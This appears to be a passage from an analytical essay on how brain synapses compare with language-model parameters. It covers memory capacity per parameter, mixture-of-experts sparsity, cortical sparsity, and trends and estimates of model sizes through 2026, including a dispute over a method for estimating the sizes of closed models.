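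A network may also retrieve much less information than its synapses could hold in total. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* treats counts of states as upper bounds that only an observer with direct access to every synapse could reach. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* shows that, in a model where each synapse is either weak or strong, the information stored eventually grows only with the square root of the number of synapses, so a hundred times as many synapses store only ten times as much. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) says there is no established framework for measuring the information in a network's connections, and proposes one for simple memory networks.

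### How much a parameter can remember

Researchers can control exactly what an artificial network is trained on and test what it retains. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, and a work city determined by the employer. The random choices amount to about 47 bits per person. They varied the number of people and the size of the model, and found that a model could store about two bits per parameter. At that rate, 100 million parameters can store the biographies of roughly four million people.

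The model can use these facts, for instance to answer a question about somebody's birthday, and not just repeat the text it saw. But reaching two bits per parameter took about 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, the capacity fell to one bit, and adding seven tokens of irrelevant text for every useful one cut it to a twentieth of that. Marking the useful text with a special token recovered most of the loss.

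*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much small language models can store by training them on sequences of random tokens. These sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The better a model predicts its training data, the fewer bits it takes to encode the data with the model's help, and the number of bits saved measures how much the model has stored. As the training data grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

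Neither figure is close to the 65,536 values a 16-bit parameter can take. Morris and colleagues found that doubling precision from 16 bits to 32 raised capacity only from 3.51 bits per parameter to 3.83. Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the parameters of trained models to eight bits each without losing any stored knowledge, but at four bits each, capacity dropped to 0.7 bits per parameter.

### A hundred trillion synapses and a trillion parameters

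The synapse figures are based on how many states an observer could tell apart with a microscope, while the parameter figures are based on how much information researchers recovered from a working network. The table applies these figures to a brain with 1e14 synapses and a model with 1e12 parameters.

| | Bits each | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses: distinguishable sizes (Bartol and colleagues) | 4.7 | 4.7e14 |
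| Synapses: small or large only (Dorkenwald and colleagues) | 0.8 | 8e13 |
| Parameters: possible values in 16-bit format | 16 | 1.6e13 |
| Parameters: random data recovered (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 3.6e12 |
| Parameters: facts recovered (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 2e12 |

Dividing the top figure by the bottom one suggests that the brain stores 235 times as much as the model, but this compares the brain's capacity with the information recovered from the model. Comparing capacity on both sides, measured by possible states, gives a ratio between 5 and 29. Nobody knows how much information the brain can recover. If it could recover a quarter of its 4.7 bits per synapse, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models did with their eight-bit parameters, it would hold about 60 times as much as the model. The two would be equal if the brain recovered only 0.02 bits per synapse.

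Such a low figure is more plausible given how few facts people recall. If Hinton is right that a model of this size stores a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, then a person stores about 2e9 bits, or 0.00002 bits per synapse. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* adds that GPT-3 could memorise whole pages after training on them once, while most people can't say which way Lincoln faces on an American penny. People also forget nearly all of their early childhood, when they have the most synapses.

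Morris and colleagues found that their models memorised individual examples until they were full, and only then began to replace them with general patterns. If a brain with 4.7e14 bits of free space worked this way, people would remember far more text than they do. Perhaps the usable capacity is much smaller, the brain discards details long before it is full, or most of the space goes to skills that no quiz can test, such as recognising a face or catching a ball.

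### Whether storage limits ability

Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that a model's parameters hold two very different things, facts and skills. A fact such as the year a small museum opened can't be worked out from anything else, so a model has to use parameters to store it. Skills such as reasoning and following instructions are more like programs, which can get shorter as they get better.

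To test this, Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure, and put them to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose with the logarithm of model size, closely enough for Li to estimate a model's size from its score to within a factor of about three. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. If factual recall had improved at the rate reported for general ability, scores would have risen about 1.3 percentage points a month, but they rose only about a tenth as fast, a rate statistically indistinguishable from zero.

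The number of parameters that match one synapse therefore depends on what the model is for. A parameter can store about as much obscure factual knowledge in 2026 as it could in 2023. But better training has made each parameter several times more useful for reasoning, which lowers any estimate of how many parameters match a synapse for that purpose. A transformative model needs both knowledge and reasoning, but it can look up obscure facts, while its ability to reason has to be in the model itself. This weakens the case for deriving the model's size from the brain's storage capacity.

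*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* uses GPT-3 to argue that a synapse isn't worth many parameters. GPT-3 has about a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. If each synapse is worth many parameters, as some neuroscientific results seem to imply, GPT-3 should know and do less than a hundred-thousandth of what a person can. The essay argues that this is too low, because it is hard to say what the other 99,999 things could be if each needs a whole GPT-3. This argument relies on an impression of GPT-3's abilities and assumes that ability grows in proportion to size. According to the scaling laws, each further improvement takes a larger increase in size than the last, so a system a thousand times larger need not do a thousand times as many things.

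### Mice, bees and moths

Researchers can test how many parameters a synapse is worth by comparing models with animals, without knowing what a synapse stores. A mouse has about 1e12 synapses, and Cotra thought that models much smaller than a mouse's brain might be unable to learn complex new behaviours. She wrote that the evidence for such learning was solid in mice but more ambiguous in smaller animals. She also expected a mouse-sized model trained specifically to learn new tasks to be considerably better at it than a mouse, because evolution shaped mice to survive and reproduce.

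At one parameter per synapse, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about the size of three mouse brains. It can write software, which mice can't, but a mouse can run across a cluttered room and feed itself. Because the comparison depends so much on the choice of task, a useful test needs a task that both the animal and the network can attempt.

Shor's comparison of bees with an image network meets that condition, and its figures for computation can give a rough exchange rate between synapses and parameters. The network used about 2e7 FLOP per image. At Cotra's ratio of 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass, it would have between 200,000 and 20 million parameters. Shor counted a third of a bee's billion synapses as relevant, or about 3e8, so one parameter would be worth roughly 17 to 1,700 synapses. Shah allowed a factor of about 50 for everything else a bee does with the same tissue,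 which would lower the range to between 0.3 and 33. One synapse per parameter is within that range, but near the bottom.

Poor eyesight may have held the bees back. Shor calculated that a bee saw the pictures in the maze at a resolution of only 20 by 20 points. Even when the right answer was an identical copy of the first picture, the bees found it only about 60 percent of the time, the same as when they had to match by category. With a clearer view they might have done better, which would raise the estimate of how many parameters one of their synapses is worth. In the comments on Shor's post, one reader objected that engineers can often cut the computation in such a network at least tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Some of their methods remove weights close to zero, so the network may also have had more parameters than it needed, which would lower the estimate.

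Insects may owe some of their ability to learn from few examples to the wiring of their brains. *Putting a bug in ML* (2018) describes a computer model of the part of a moth's nervous system that processes smells. Trained to read handwritten digits from only one to ten examples of each, the model outperformed standard machine learning methods, including ordinary neural networks, and matched specialised methods that need prior training on other data. The result is limited to one simple task and very little data, but it shows that the value of a connection depends on the amount of training data. Synapses may be worth more than parameters when examples are scarce and less when they are plentiful.

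A broader test would have to cover an animal's whole range of behaviour. Another reader of Shor's post suggested asking how much of a bee's behaviour engineers could reproduce in a drone by combining existing programs. If programs totalling 1e7 parameters could navigate, forage and learn new flowers as well as a bee, one parameter would be worth a hundred synapses. If 1e11 well-trained parameters still could not match the bee, a synapse would be worth more than a hundred parameters.

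When a model is compared with people, its success would be much more informative than its failure. If a model with 1e12 parameters could do everything a remote worker does, one parameter would be worth at least a hundred synapses for that kind of work. If the model failed, the cause could just as easily be its training as its size.

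## Whether parameter counts are comparable when only part of a network is active

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. A brain with 1e14 synapses is 36 times larger than the model by the total count and almost a thousand times larger by the active count. Most of the largest open models now have a similar gap between the two counts, so a comparison with the brain depends heavily on which one it uses.

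### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Each layer of a language model applies attention and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that single network with many, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token.

By the time a token reaches the layer, it is a list of several thousand numbers. A small component called the router multiplies these numbers by its own learned weights, which gives one score per expert. The layer then runs the experts with the highest scores, say the top two of eight, and adds their outputs together in proportion to the scores:

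y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x)

Here x is the token's list of numbers, E₁(x) and E₂(x) are the outputs of the two experts, and g₁ and g₂ are their shares. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.2, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The next layer repeats the process with its own router and experts.

The other six experts do no arithmetic for this token, but they have to stay in memory because the model may use them for the next one. Adding experts therefore increases the number of parameters stored but hardly changes the computation per token. For example, a South Korean government project produced the model in *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), which has 192 experts per layer and 519 billion parameters, and its successor in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which has 256 experts per layer and 688 billion parameters. Both run eight of these experts for each token, plus one that is always on, and both use 33 billion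 parameters per token.

Routers are hard to train because, without correction, they send most tokens to a few experts, which improve while the rest learn almost nothing. In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) limited how many tokens each expert could take and penalised uneven use. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) adjusted each expert's score after every training step so that neglected experts got more tokens. The first few layers of *DeepSeek-V4* replace the learned router with a fixed rule that always sends the same token to the same experts.

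### From GShard to the models of 2026

Cotra's exception to the usual ratio of computation to parameters is GShard, which Lepikhin and colleagues built to translate 100 languages into English. When they increased the model's parameters 16-fold, from 37.5 billion to 600 billion, the computation needed for training rose only 3.6-fold, from 6 to 22 core-years on Google's chips. Their best dense model had 2.3 billion parameters, took 235 core-years to train, and translated less well.

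The exception has since become the normal design for large open models. The table lists some of these models, with GPT-3 for comparison. The figures for Mixtral come from *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), and those for the three 2025 models come from *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026). The last column is twice the active share because each active parameter takes two FLOP.

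| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share | FLOP per stored parameter per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% | 2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2024 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 0.11 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | 0.064 |
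| A.X K2 | 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | 0.096 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 0.061 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 0.074 |

The number of experts has grown along with total size. Kimi K3, the base model for K3.1 Pro, has 896 experts and runs 16 of them, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

Even the active count can vary within one model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a network that uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing input and 16 billion when generating output. The main network stores 552 billion parameters, and a memory called Engram, from which the model looks up a few entries at a time, stores another 196 billion. A lookup takes very little arithmetic, so these parameters add storage with even less computation than extra experts would.

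### What sparsity does to the estimate

Kimi K2 performs 6.4e10 FLOP per pass with its 32 billion active parameters. That is 0.064 FLOP for each of the trillion parameters it stores, about a sixteenth of the bottom of Cotra's range of 1 to 100. At 4 passes per subjective second, the model performs 0.256 FLOP per stored parameter per subjective second, compared with 30 in her central estimate.

The table scales Kimi K2 up to brain size in three ways, keeping its active share at 3.2 percent.

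| Quantity matched to Cotra's estimate | FLOP per subjective second | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 1e16 | 3.9e16 | 1.25e15 |
| Active parameters | 2.4e15 | 9.4e15 | 3e14 |
| Total parameters | 7.7e13 | 3e14 | 9.6e12 |

With this design, no single model matches both of Cotra's central figures. A model that performs 1e16 FLOP per subjective second has 130 times as many parameters as she expected, and a model with 3e14 parameters performs 1/130 of the computation she expected. The larger parameter count, 3.9e16, is within her full range of 1e13 to 1e17, but only because the top of that range corresponds to a network that makes one pass every ten seconds.

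Her training formula was meant for networks that use all their parameters, so it doesn't specify which count to use. For the model in the first row, using total parameters would make training data and computation 49 times higher than in her central case, while using active parameters would make them 3 times higher. For the model in the last row, with total parameters, data stays the same and computation falls by a factor of 130.

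Cotra expected researchers to do more arithmetic with each parameter, but they now do less within a single pass. Kimi K2 performs about one-thirtieth as much arithmetic per stored parameter as GPT-3. Developers found that they could improve a model by storing more parameters without using much more computation.

The ratio of active to total parameters also doesn't seem to have a natural lower limit. Sarkar and colleagues, at Amazon, fitted a scaling law to sparse models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. For a fixed amount of computation, the predicted loss kept falling as the models became sparser, up to the limit of their data, where 98.5 percent of the parameters are idle for any given token. They found an optimal level of sparsity only when they accounted for hardware limits. On four servers running for five days, models with more than 96 percent of their parameters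 idle ran too inefficiently to finish the planned training.

*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments at Tencent, also finds that the best share of active parameters shrinks as total size grows. A brain-sized model built this way might therefore be sparser than Kimi K2 and further from Cotra's ratio. How much further would depend on memory and communication between chips, which are hardware constraints unrelated to the brain.

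### Which count predicts performance

In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026) trained sparse models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on the same number of tokens. Total parameters alone accounted for 93 percent of the variation in loss, and active parameters alone for 64 percent. Li found that total parameters also track factual recall better. When Liew and colleagues added the ratio of available experts to running experts, it and total parameters together accounted for 98 percent of the variation in loss. Of two models with the same total, the one that ran a larger share of its experts generally did better, so idle parameters contributed less than active ones.

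The effective size of a sparse model can be estimated by finding the dense model that performs equally well. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained over 300 models and concluded that neither the total nor the active parameter count is a reliable guide by itself. They then trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense one with 6.1 billion, on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the computation. They also cite an earlier sparse model, DeepSeekMoE, that performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion parameters.

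*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) offers a different test. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, and here it classifies statements as true or false. Probes make fewer errors on larger dense models, so a sparse model's probe error indicates which size of dense model it resembles. The last two rows of the table give estimates interpolated between the published errors on a logarithmic scale.

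| Sparse model | Total | Active | Comparable dense model | Share of total | Multiple of active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 16 billion | 2.8 billion | 7 billion | 44% | 2.5 |
| Tian and colleagues' test model | 17.5 billion | 0.85 billion | 6.1 billion | 35% | 7.2 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 34.7 billion | 3 billion | 13 billion | 38% | 4.4 |
| Gemma-4 26B-A4B | 25.8 billion | 4 billion | 15 billion | 59% | 3.8 |

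In all four cases, the total parameter count is closer than the active count to the size of the comparable dense model, though only slightly for DeepSeekMoE. The total count is too high by a factor of about two or three, while the active count is too low by a factor of between two and a half and seven. These models are small, and three of the four are less sparse than the largest models of this kind, for which both errors could well be greater.

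The answer also depends on the task. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse and dense models that were equally good at predicting text. They did equally well on tests of world knowledge and language understanding, but the sparser models did worse at reading comprehension. Abnar and colleagues suspect that this is because a sparse model does less computation per token. Letting models write out intermediate steps helped sparse models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters, which fits that explanation. This suggests that total parameters are the better measure of a model's knowledge, but that its ability to reason depends more on how much computation it does.

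Neither total nor active parameter count is a good basis for comparing models across generations. DeepSeek-AI reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash roughly matches that of V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the total parameters (or nearly half, if Engram is included). It attributes part of the gain to better training data.

### How much data a sparse model needs

At a fixed training budget, the best sparse model has fewer active parameters and trains on more tokens than the best dense model. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, using more than 280 training runs with up to 5 billion total parameters. These are some of the optimal designs their law gives.

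| Training FLOP | Experts | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e20 | 1 (dense) | 1.7 billion | 9.7 billion | 6 |
| 1e20 | 32 | 0.67 billion | 24.9 billion | 37 |
| 1e22 | 1 (dense) | 18.8 billion | 88.6 billion | 5 |
| 1e22 | 32 | 12.2 billion | 136.9 billion | 11 |

A model with 32 experts needs 6.5 times as much data per active parameter as a dense model at the smaller budget, but only 2.4 times as much at the larger one. If that trend continued, the difference would disappear long before models reached brain scale, and active parameters would be the right count to use in a formula for training data.

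Tian and colleagues' laws suggest the opposite. They imply that a sparse model needs 2.4 times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense one at 1e20 FLOP, and that this multiple rises slowly with computation. Extrapolated to 1e31 FLOP, the computation needed to train a dense model with 3e14 parameters, the multiple is about 12. Using total instead of active parameters in Cotra's formula multiplies the data for a model like Kimi K2 by 16, so on this evidence total parameters would be nearly right. However, the two groups used different designs, and 1e31 FLOP is more than ten orders of magnitude beyond the runs from which Tian and colleagues derived their rule. It is still unknown which parameter count is right for the data term at brain scale, and the choice changes the estimate of training computation by about a factor of ten.

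All these laws assume that no data is repeated. By the Chinchilla law, a model with 3e14 active parameters would need 6e15 tokens, even without adjusting for sparsity. DeepSeek-AI trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, so a developer with that much data would have to repeat it about 130 times.

Repeating training data hurts sparse models more than dense ones. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained dense and sparse models with the same number of active parameters on a fixed number of tokens, while reducing the number of unique tokens. Eight repetitions did little harm to small dense models, but sparse models began to degrade at four, and at 32 they did worse than the dense models they had beaten at fewer repetitions.

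The damage from repeating training text depended on total parameters, so inactive parameters are a drawback for a developer who runs short of text. Repetition harmed a dense model with 200 million parameters about as much as sparse models with 80 million active parameters and roughly 200 million in total. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, kept sparse models ahead even after 64 repetitions, but no method did as well as fresh data.

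### Sparse activity in the brain

Limited energy also keeps most of the brain's neurons idle at any moment. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003), the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated how much energy the human cortex has available for signalling and how much one spike uses. Dividing the first by the second gives an average of about 0.16 spikes per second for each neuron, or one every six seconds. A strongly active neuron fires tens of times a second. If active neurons fire 50 times a second and the rest are silent, the cortex has enough energy for only 0.3 percent of its neurons to be active at once. Lennie concluded that the limit is possibly below 1 percent.

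Later measurements suggest a somewhat looser limit. Alle, Roth and Geiger (2009), in *Energy-Efficient Action Potentials in Hippocampal Mossy Fibers*, found that spikes in one type of rat nerve fibre used only about 1.3 times the theoretical minimum energy, while earlier budgets had assumed about four times. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, recorded from awake rats with a method that also picks up quiet neurons. They found that, at any instant, a sound typically made fewer than 5 percent of the neurons fire faster than 20 times a second.

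These percentages resemble the active shares of sparse models, and the resemblance has a real basis. In both cases, keeping a connection takes fewer resources than using it, so it is efficient to have many and use few at a time. But how closely the numbers match depends on the time window. At an average of 0.16 spikes a second, about 4 percent of cortical neurons fire in a quarter of a second, which is the length of one pass at 4 passes per second. Over a minute, nearly all of them would fire if they all had the average rate.

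The brain's sparsity is also much finer-grained. One expert in A.X K2 has about 44 million parameters, judging by the dimensions in its report, and the model has to run all of them or none. In the brain, each neuron, with its few thousand synapses, can be active or silent separately. Artificial neurons often output zero too, but a chip usually does the arithmetic for them anyway, so this doesn't reduce the FLOP used.

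Nothing in the brain corresponds closely to a router that scores the experts before any of them run. Whether a neuron fires depends on the signals it receives, including those from neighbours that suppress it. The amount of brain activity also varies from moment to moment, while a typical sparse model runs the same number of experts for every token. Developers train routers to use all experts about equally, whereas some neurons fire far more often than others.

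Cotra's central figure for the brain, about one FLOP per synapse per second, already accounts for this sparsity because it is based on a count of spikes. At 4 passes a second, Kimi K2 performs 0.26 FLOP per stored parameter per second, and GPT-3 performs 8. The brain's ratio is therefore closer to a sparse model's than to the 30 Cotra used. A model with the brain's ratio and 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would have 1e16 parameters.

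### The count to set beside the synapses

A synapse count includes every synapse, however rarely it carries a spike, so the comparable figure for a model is its total parameter count. A model also soon uses most of the parameters it skips on any one token. If a layer picked 8 of its 256 experts at random for each token, a text of 100 tokens would use about 96 percent of the experts.

A model's active parameters should be compared with the synapses in use during one pass. If 4 percent of a brain's 1e14 synapses are in use, that is 4e12 synapses, about 125 times Kimi K2's 32 billion active parameters. Comparing all the synapses with all of Kimi K2's parameters gives a similar ratio of 100. Comparing all the synapses with only the active parameters gives about 3,000, because it counts the brain's idle connections but not the model's.

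Reducing a sparse model's total to the size of the dense model it can match would make Kimi K2 perhaps a third or a fifth as large. This adjustment is right for a comparison with GPT-3 but not for one with the brain, because the brain is just as sparse as Kimi K2 and its total would not be reduced.

The best reason to apply some discount anyway is that the brain's finer sparsity may make better use of each connection. Liew and colleagues tested a version of this idea by dividing the same number of parameters among more, smaller experts, from 64 up to 512. The loss changed by only about 1 percent, which by their formula is equivalent to having about 20 percent more parameters, and the best results came from 128 or 256 experts, not 512. Finer division therefore made little difference to how useful each parameter was over that range. But even the smallest of these experts is far larger than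 a neuron's set of synapses, so the experiment can't rule out a larger effect at that scale.

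## How model sizes from 2020 to 2026 compare with the brain-based estimate

The largest leading model with a published size, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8e12 parameters. That is 107 times fewer than Cotra's median estimate of 3e14, and 3.6 times fewer than 1e13, the bottom of the range Cotra got by varying how much arithmetic a network performs per parameter.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the sizes of their best models secret. For those models, the table uses Li's estimates, which are based on how many obscure facts each model can reproduce. It also includes one estimate by Benjamin and Lawrence, who reanalysed Li's data. All the figures are total parameter counts.

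| Year | Model | Total parameters | Source of the figure | Times below 3e14 | Times below 1e13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | Published | 1,700 | 57 |
| 2021 | Gopher | 280 billion | Published | 1,100 | 36 |
| 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | Published | 570 | 19 |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | 70 billion | Published | 4,300 | 140 |
| 2022 | PaLM | 540 billion | Published | 560 | 19 |
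| 2023 | GPT-4 | 670 billion | Estimate by Li | 450 | 15 |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 720 billion | Estimate by Li | 420 | 14 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | Published | 740 | 25 |
| 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | Published | 300 | 10 |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 4.1 trillion | Estimate by Li | 73 | 2.4 |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 trillion | Estimate by Li | 57 | 1.9 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | Estimate by Li | 31 | 1.0 |
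| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 1.5 trillion | Estimate by Benjamin and Lawrence | 200 | 6.7 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Published | 190 | 6.3 |
| 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | Published | 300 | 10 |
| 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Published | 110 | 3.6 |

### Growth, a pause and renewed growth

The large dense models of 2021 and 2022 came from companies following the earlier scaling law, which favoured size over data. Google's PaLM has three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and is still the largest dense model in the table. The Chinchilla law and the cost of serving millions of users then gave developers reasons to build smaller models.

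In December 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best closed models had shrunk too. Larger models cost more to run and usually generate text more slowly, so prices and speeds give some indication of size. Epoch AI put GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 400 billion, compared with a reported 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. Li's estimates show no such fall, because they are 2.7 times lower than these figures for GPT-4 and 3.6 times higher for GPT-4o. How much OpenAI's models shrank is therefore uncertain, but by either method they stayed far below 1e13 parameters.

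Open models grew again once developers adopted sparse designs. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, in July 2025. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Kimi K3's developers observed that open models had since stayed around that size while reinforcement learning improved, and they expected this approach to reach a limit. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* reports that the largest Chinese models before K3 were DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, each with 1.6 trillion parameters.

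K3 raised the record to 2.8 trillion parameters in July 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), and Prothom Alo reports that MiniMax is developing a 2.7-trillion-parameter model. Moonshot plans to make its next flagship larger than K3, according to *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

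The largest published model size in the table grew 16-fold in the six years from GPT-3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, or about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, leading models would reach 1e13 parameters in about three years and 3e14 in about ten.

Developers could have built much larger models earlier. Google's Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021, and later that year Alibaba's M6-10T had 10 trillion, the bottom of Cotra's range. Both were research projects that showed how to train very sparse models at low cost, and both were far less capable than later models with fewer parameters. Developers size their leading models according to what they think is worth paying for, which is usually well below the largest size they could build.

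### Estimating closed models from the facts they know

In April 2026, Li used the link between a model's size and its recall of obscure facts to estimate the sizes that companies keep secret. Li's test has 1,400 questions, divided equally into seven levels of difficulty. The easiest include the capital of Portugal, a mid-level one covers when a university in Taiwan was founded, and many of the hardest cover what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li sorted the questions using six models of increasing size, assigning each question to the level of the smallest model that could answer it. The seventh level was for questions that all six got wrong.

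A correct answer scores one point, a refusal zero and a wrong answer minus one. Li then fitted a straight line to the average scores of 89 open models:

score = 0.132 + 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

A model with ten times as many parameters scores 14.7 percentage points higher on average. Size accounts for about 92 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.917).

GPT-5.5 scored 71.9 percent, which corresponds to 9.7 trillion parameters, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0 percent, which corresponds to 5.3 trillion. Both estimates depend on extending the line past the data, because the largest open model in the sample has 1.6 trillion parameters. A model of that size on the line would score about 60 percent, so GPT-5.5's score, 12 points higher, implies a model six times as large. Li's 90 percent intervals are wide, from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 and from 1.8 to 15.6 trillion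 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Li checked the method by predicting the size of each open model from a line fitted to the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.6, and 88 percent of the predictions were within a factor of three. The exceptions show how much training can distort the result. The method estimated Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at seven times its actual size, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, at only 18 billion. Training a model to refuse when unsure can also make it look smaller than it is.

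The results for OpenAI's models show how uncertain the estimates are. They fall from 4.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5 to 1.0 trillion for GPT-5.4, then rise to 9.7 trillion for GPT-5.5. Li suspects that the models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 were similar in size and differed in their training data. If so, the method's estimates vary fourfold for models of about the same size. The GPT-5 figure is at least compatible with Epoch AI's estimate that the model has 50 to 300 billion active parameters. That would be 1 to 7 percent of the 4.1 trillion total, and the largest open models activate 3 to 5 percent of their parameters.

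Li also found that total parameters accounted for 79 percent of the variation in the scores of 37 sparse models, while active parameters accounted for 51 percent. This fits the idea that a model stores facts across all its experts, including those it doesn't run for a given token.

### Removing the score floors

In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's analysis and found two serious problems. One was an undocumented scoring step. Li wrote that a model's average score on a level could be negative, but the code raised every negative average to zero.

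The floor at zero mostly helps small models, which tend to guess at hard questions and get them wrong. Removing it lowers the score of models with fewer than a billion parameters from about 0.05 to about −0.39, but lowers that of models with more than 500 billion parameters only from 0.57 to 0.51. This makes the line much steeper, so an extra percentage point of score corresponds to an increase in model size of about 9 percent, rather than 17 percent with the floor.

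The other problem was the questions, 131 of which Benjamin and Lawrence flagged as ambiguous or wrong. Most of these were hard questions. For example, Greenland is the only accepted answer to a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, although there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. About a quarter of the questions on computer scientists used a name that at least two well-cited researchers share.

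After removing the floor and these questions, Benjamin and Lawrence got about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 1.1 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7. Li's estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 had been 4.0 trillion. The 90 percent interval widened from a factor of 3 in each direction to a factor of 5.7, so for GPT-5.5 it runs from about 260 billion to 8.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence warn against treating 1.5 trillion as the model's true size. They think the change shows how unreliable the method is for closed models.

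Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper in about four days and that nobody had reviewed it before publication. The reply lists estimates for every combination of scoring choices. The estimates given here are the ones that use all the open models.

| Points for a wrong answer | Negative level scores | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Raised to zero, as in the April paper | 8.8 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
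| −1 | Kept | 1.9 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
| −0.5 | Raised to zero | 8.3 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| −0.5 | Kept | 3.1 trillion | 1.8 trillion |
| 0 | None occur | 7.6 trillion | 1.7 trillion |

The ratio between the two models also depends on the scoring. They are the same size in the second row, but in the last row, GPT-5.5 is more than four times larger. Fitting the line only to sparse models raises the highest estimate for GPT-5.5 to 10.4 trillion parameters.

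Li had chosen the settings that best fitted the open models, but a good fit to those models doesn't guarantee accurate estimates for closed ones. Benjamin and Lawrence found that a penalty of a quarter of a point for wrong answers fitted the open models slightly better, but it gave sizes for the closed models that seemed too low to them. Li concluded that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. In a later version of the paper, Li dropped the penalty, which also makes the floor irrelevant.

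The replication reproduced the relationship between size and factual recall, and the finding that newer open models recall no more than older ones of the same size. Total parameters still fit the data better than active parameters, though by less than the R² values suggest. Most of the sparse models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range automatically lowers the R². When each count is tested on a model left out of the fit, the typical error is a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones.

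The dispute matters less for the comparison with the brain than you might expect from the size of the corrections. The estimates for GPT-5.5 range from 1.5 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and Cotra's median is 29 to 200 times larger. It is ten times larger than even the top of Li's original interval, 28.7 trillion. The method can't be used to tell whether GPT-5.5 has reached 1e13 parameters, because that number is near the top of the range of estimates.

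The same approach may become less useful over time. One reader of the replication pointed out that developers have little commercial reason to teach their models ever more obscure facts. If they use that capacity for synthetic data and reinforcement learning instead, a large model could know no more trivia than a smaller one.

### What models of this size can do

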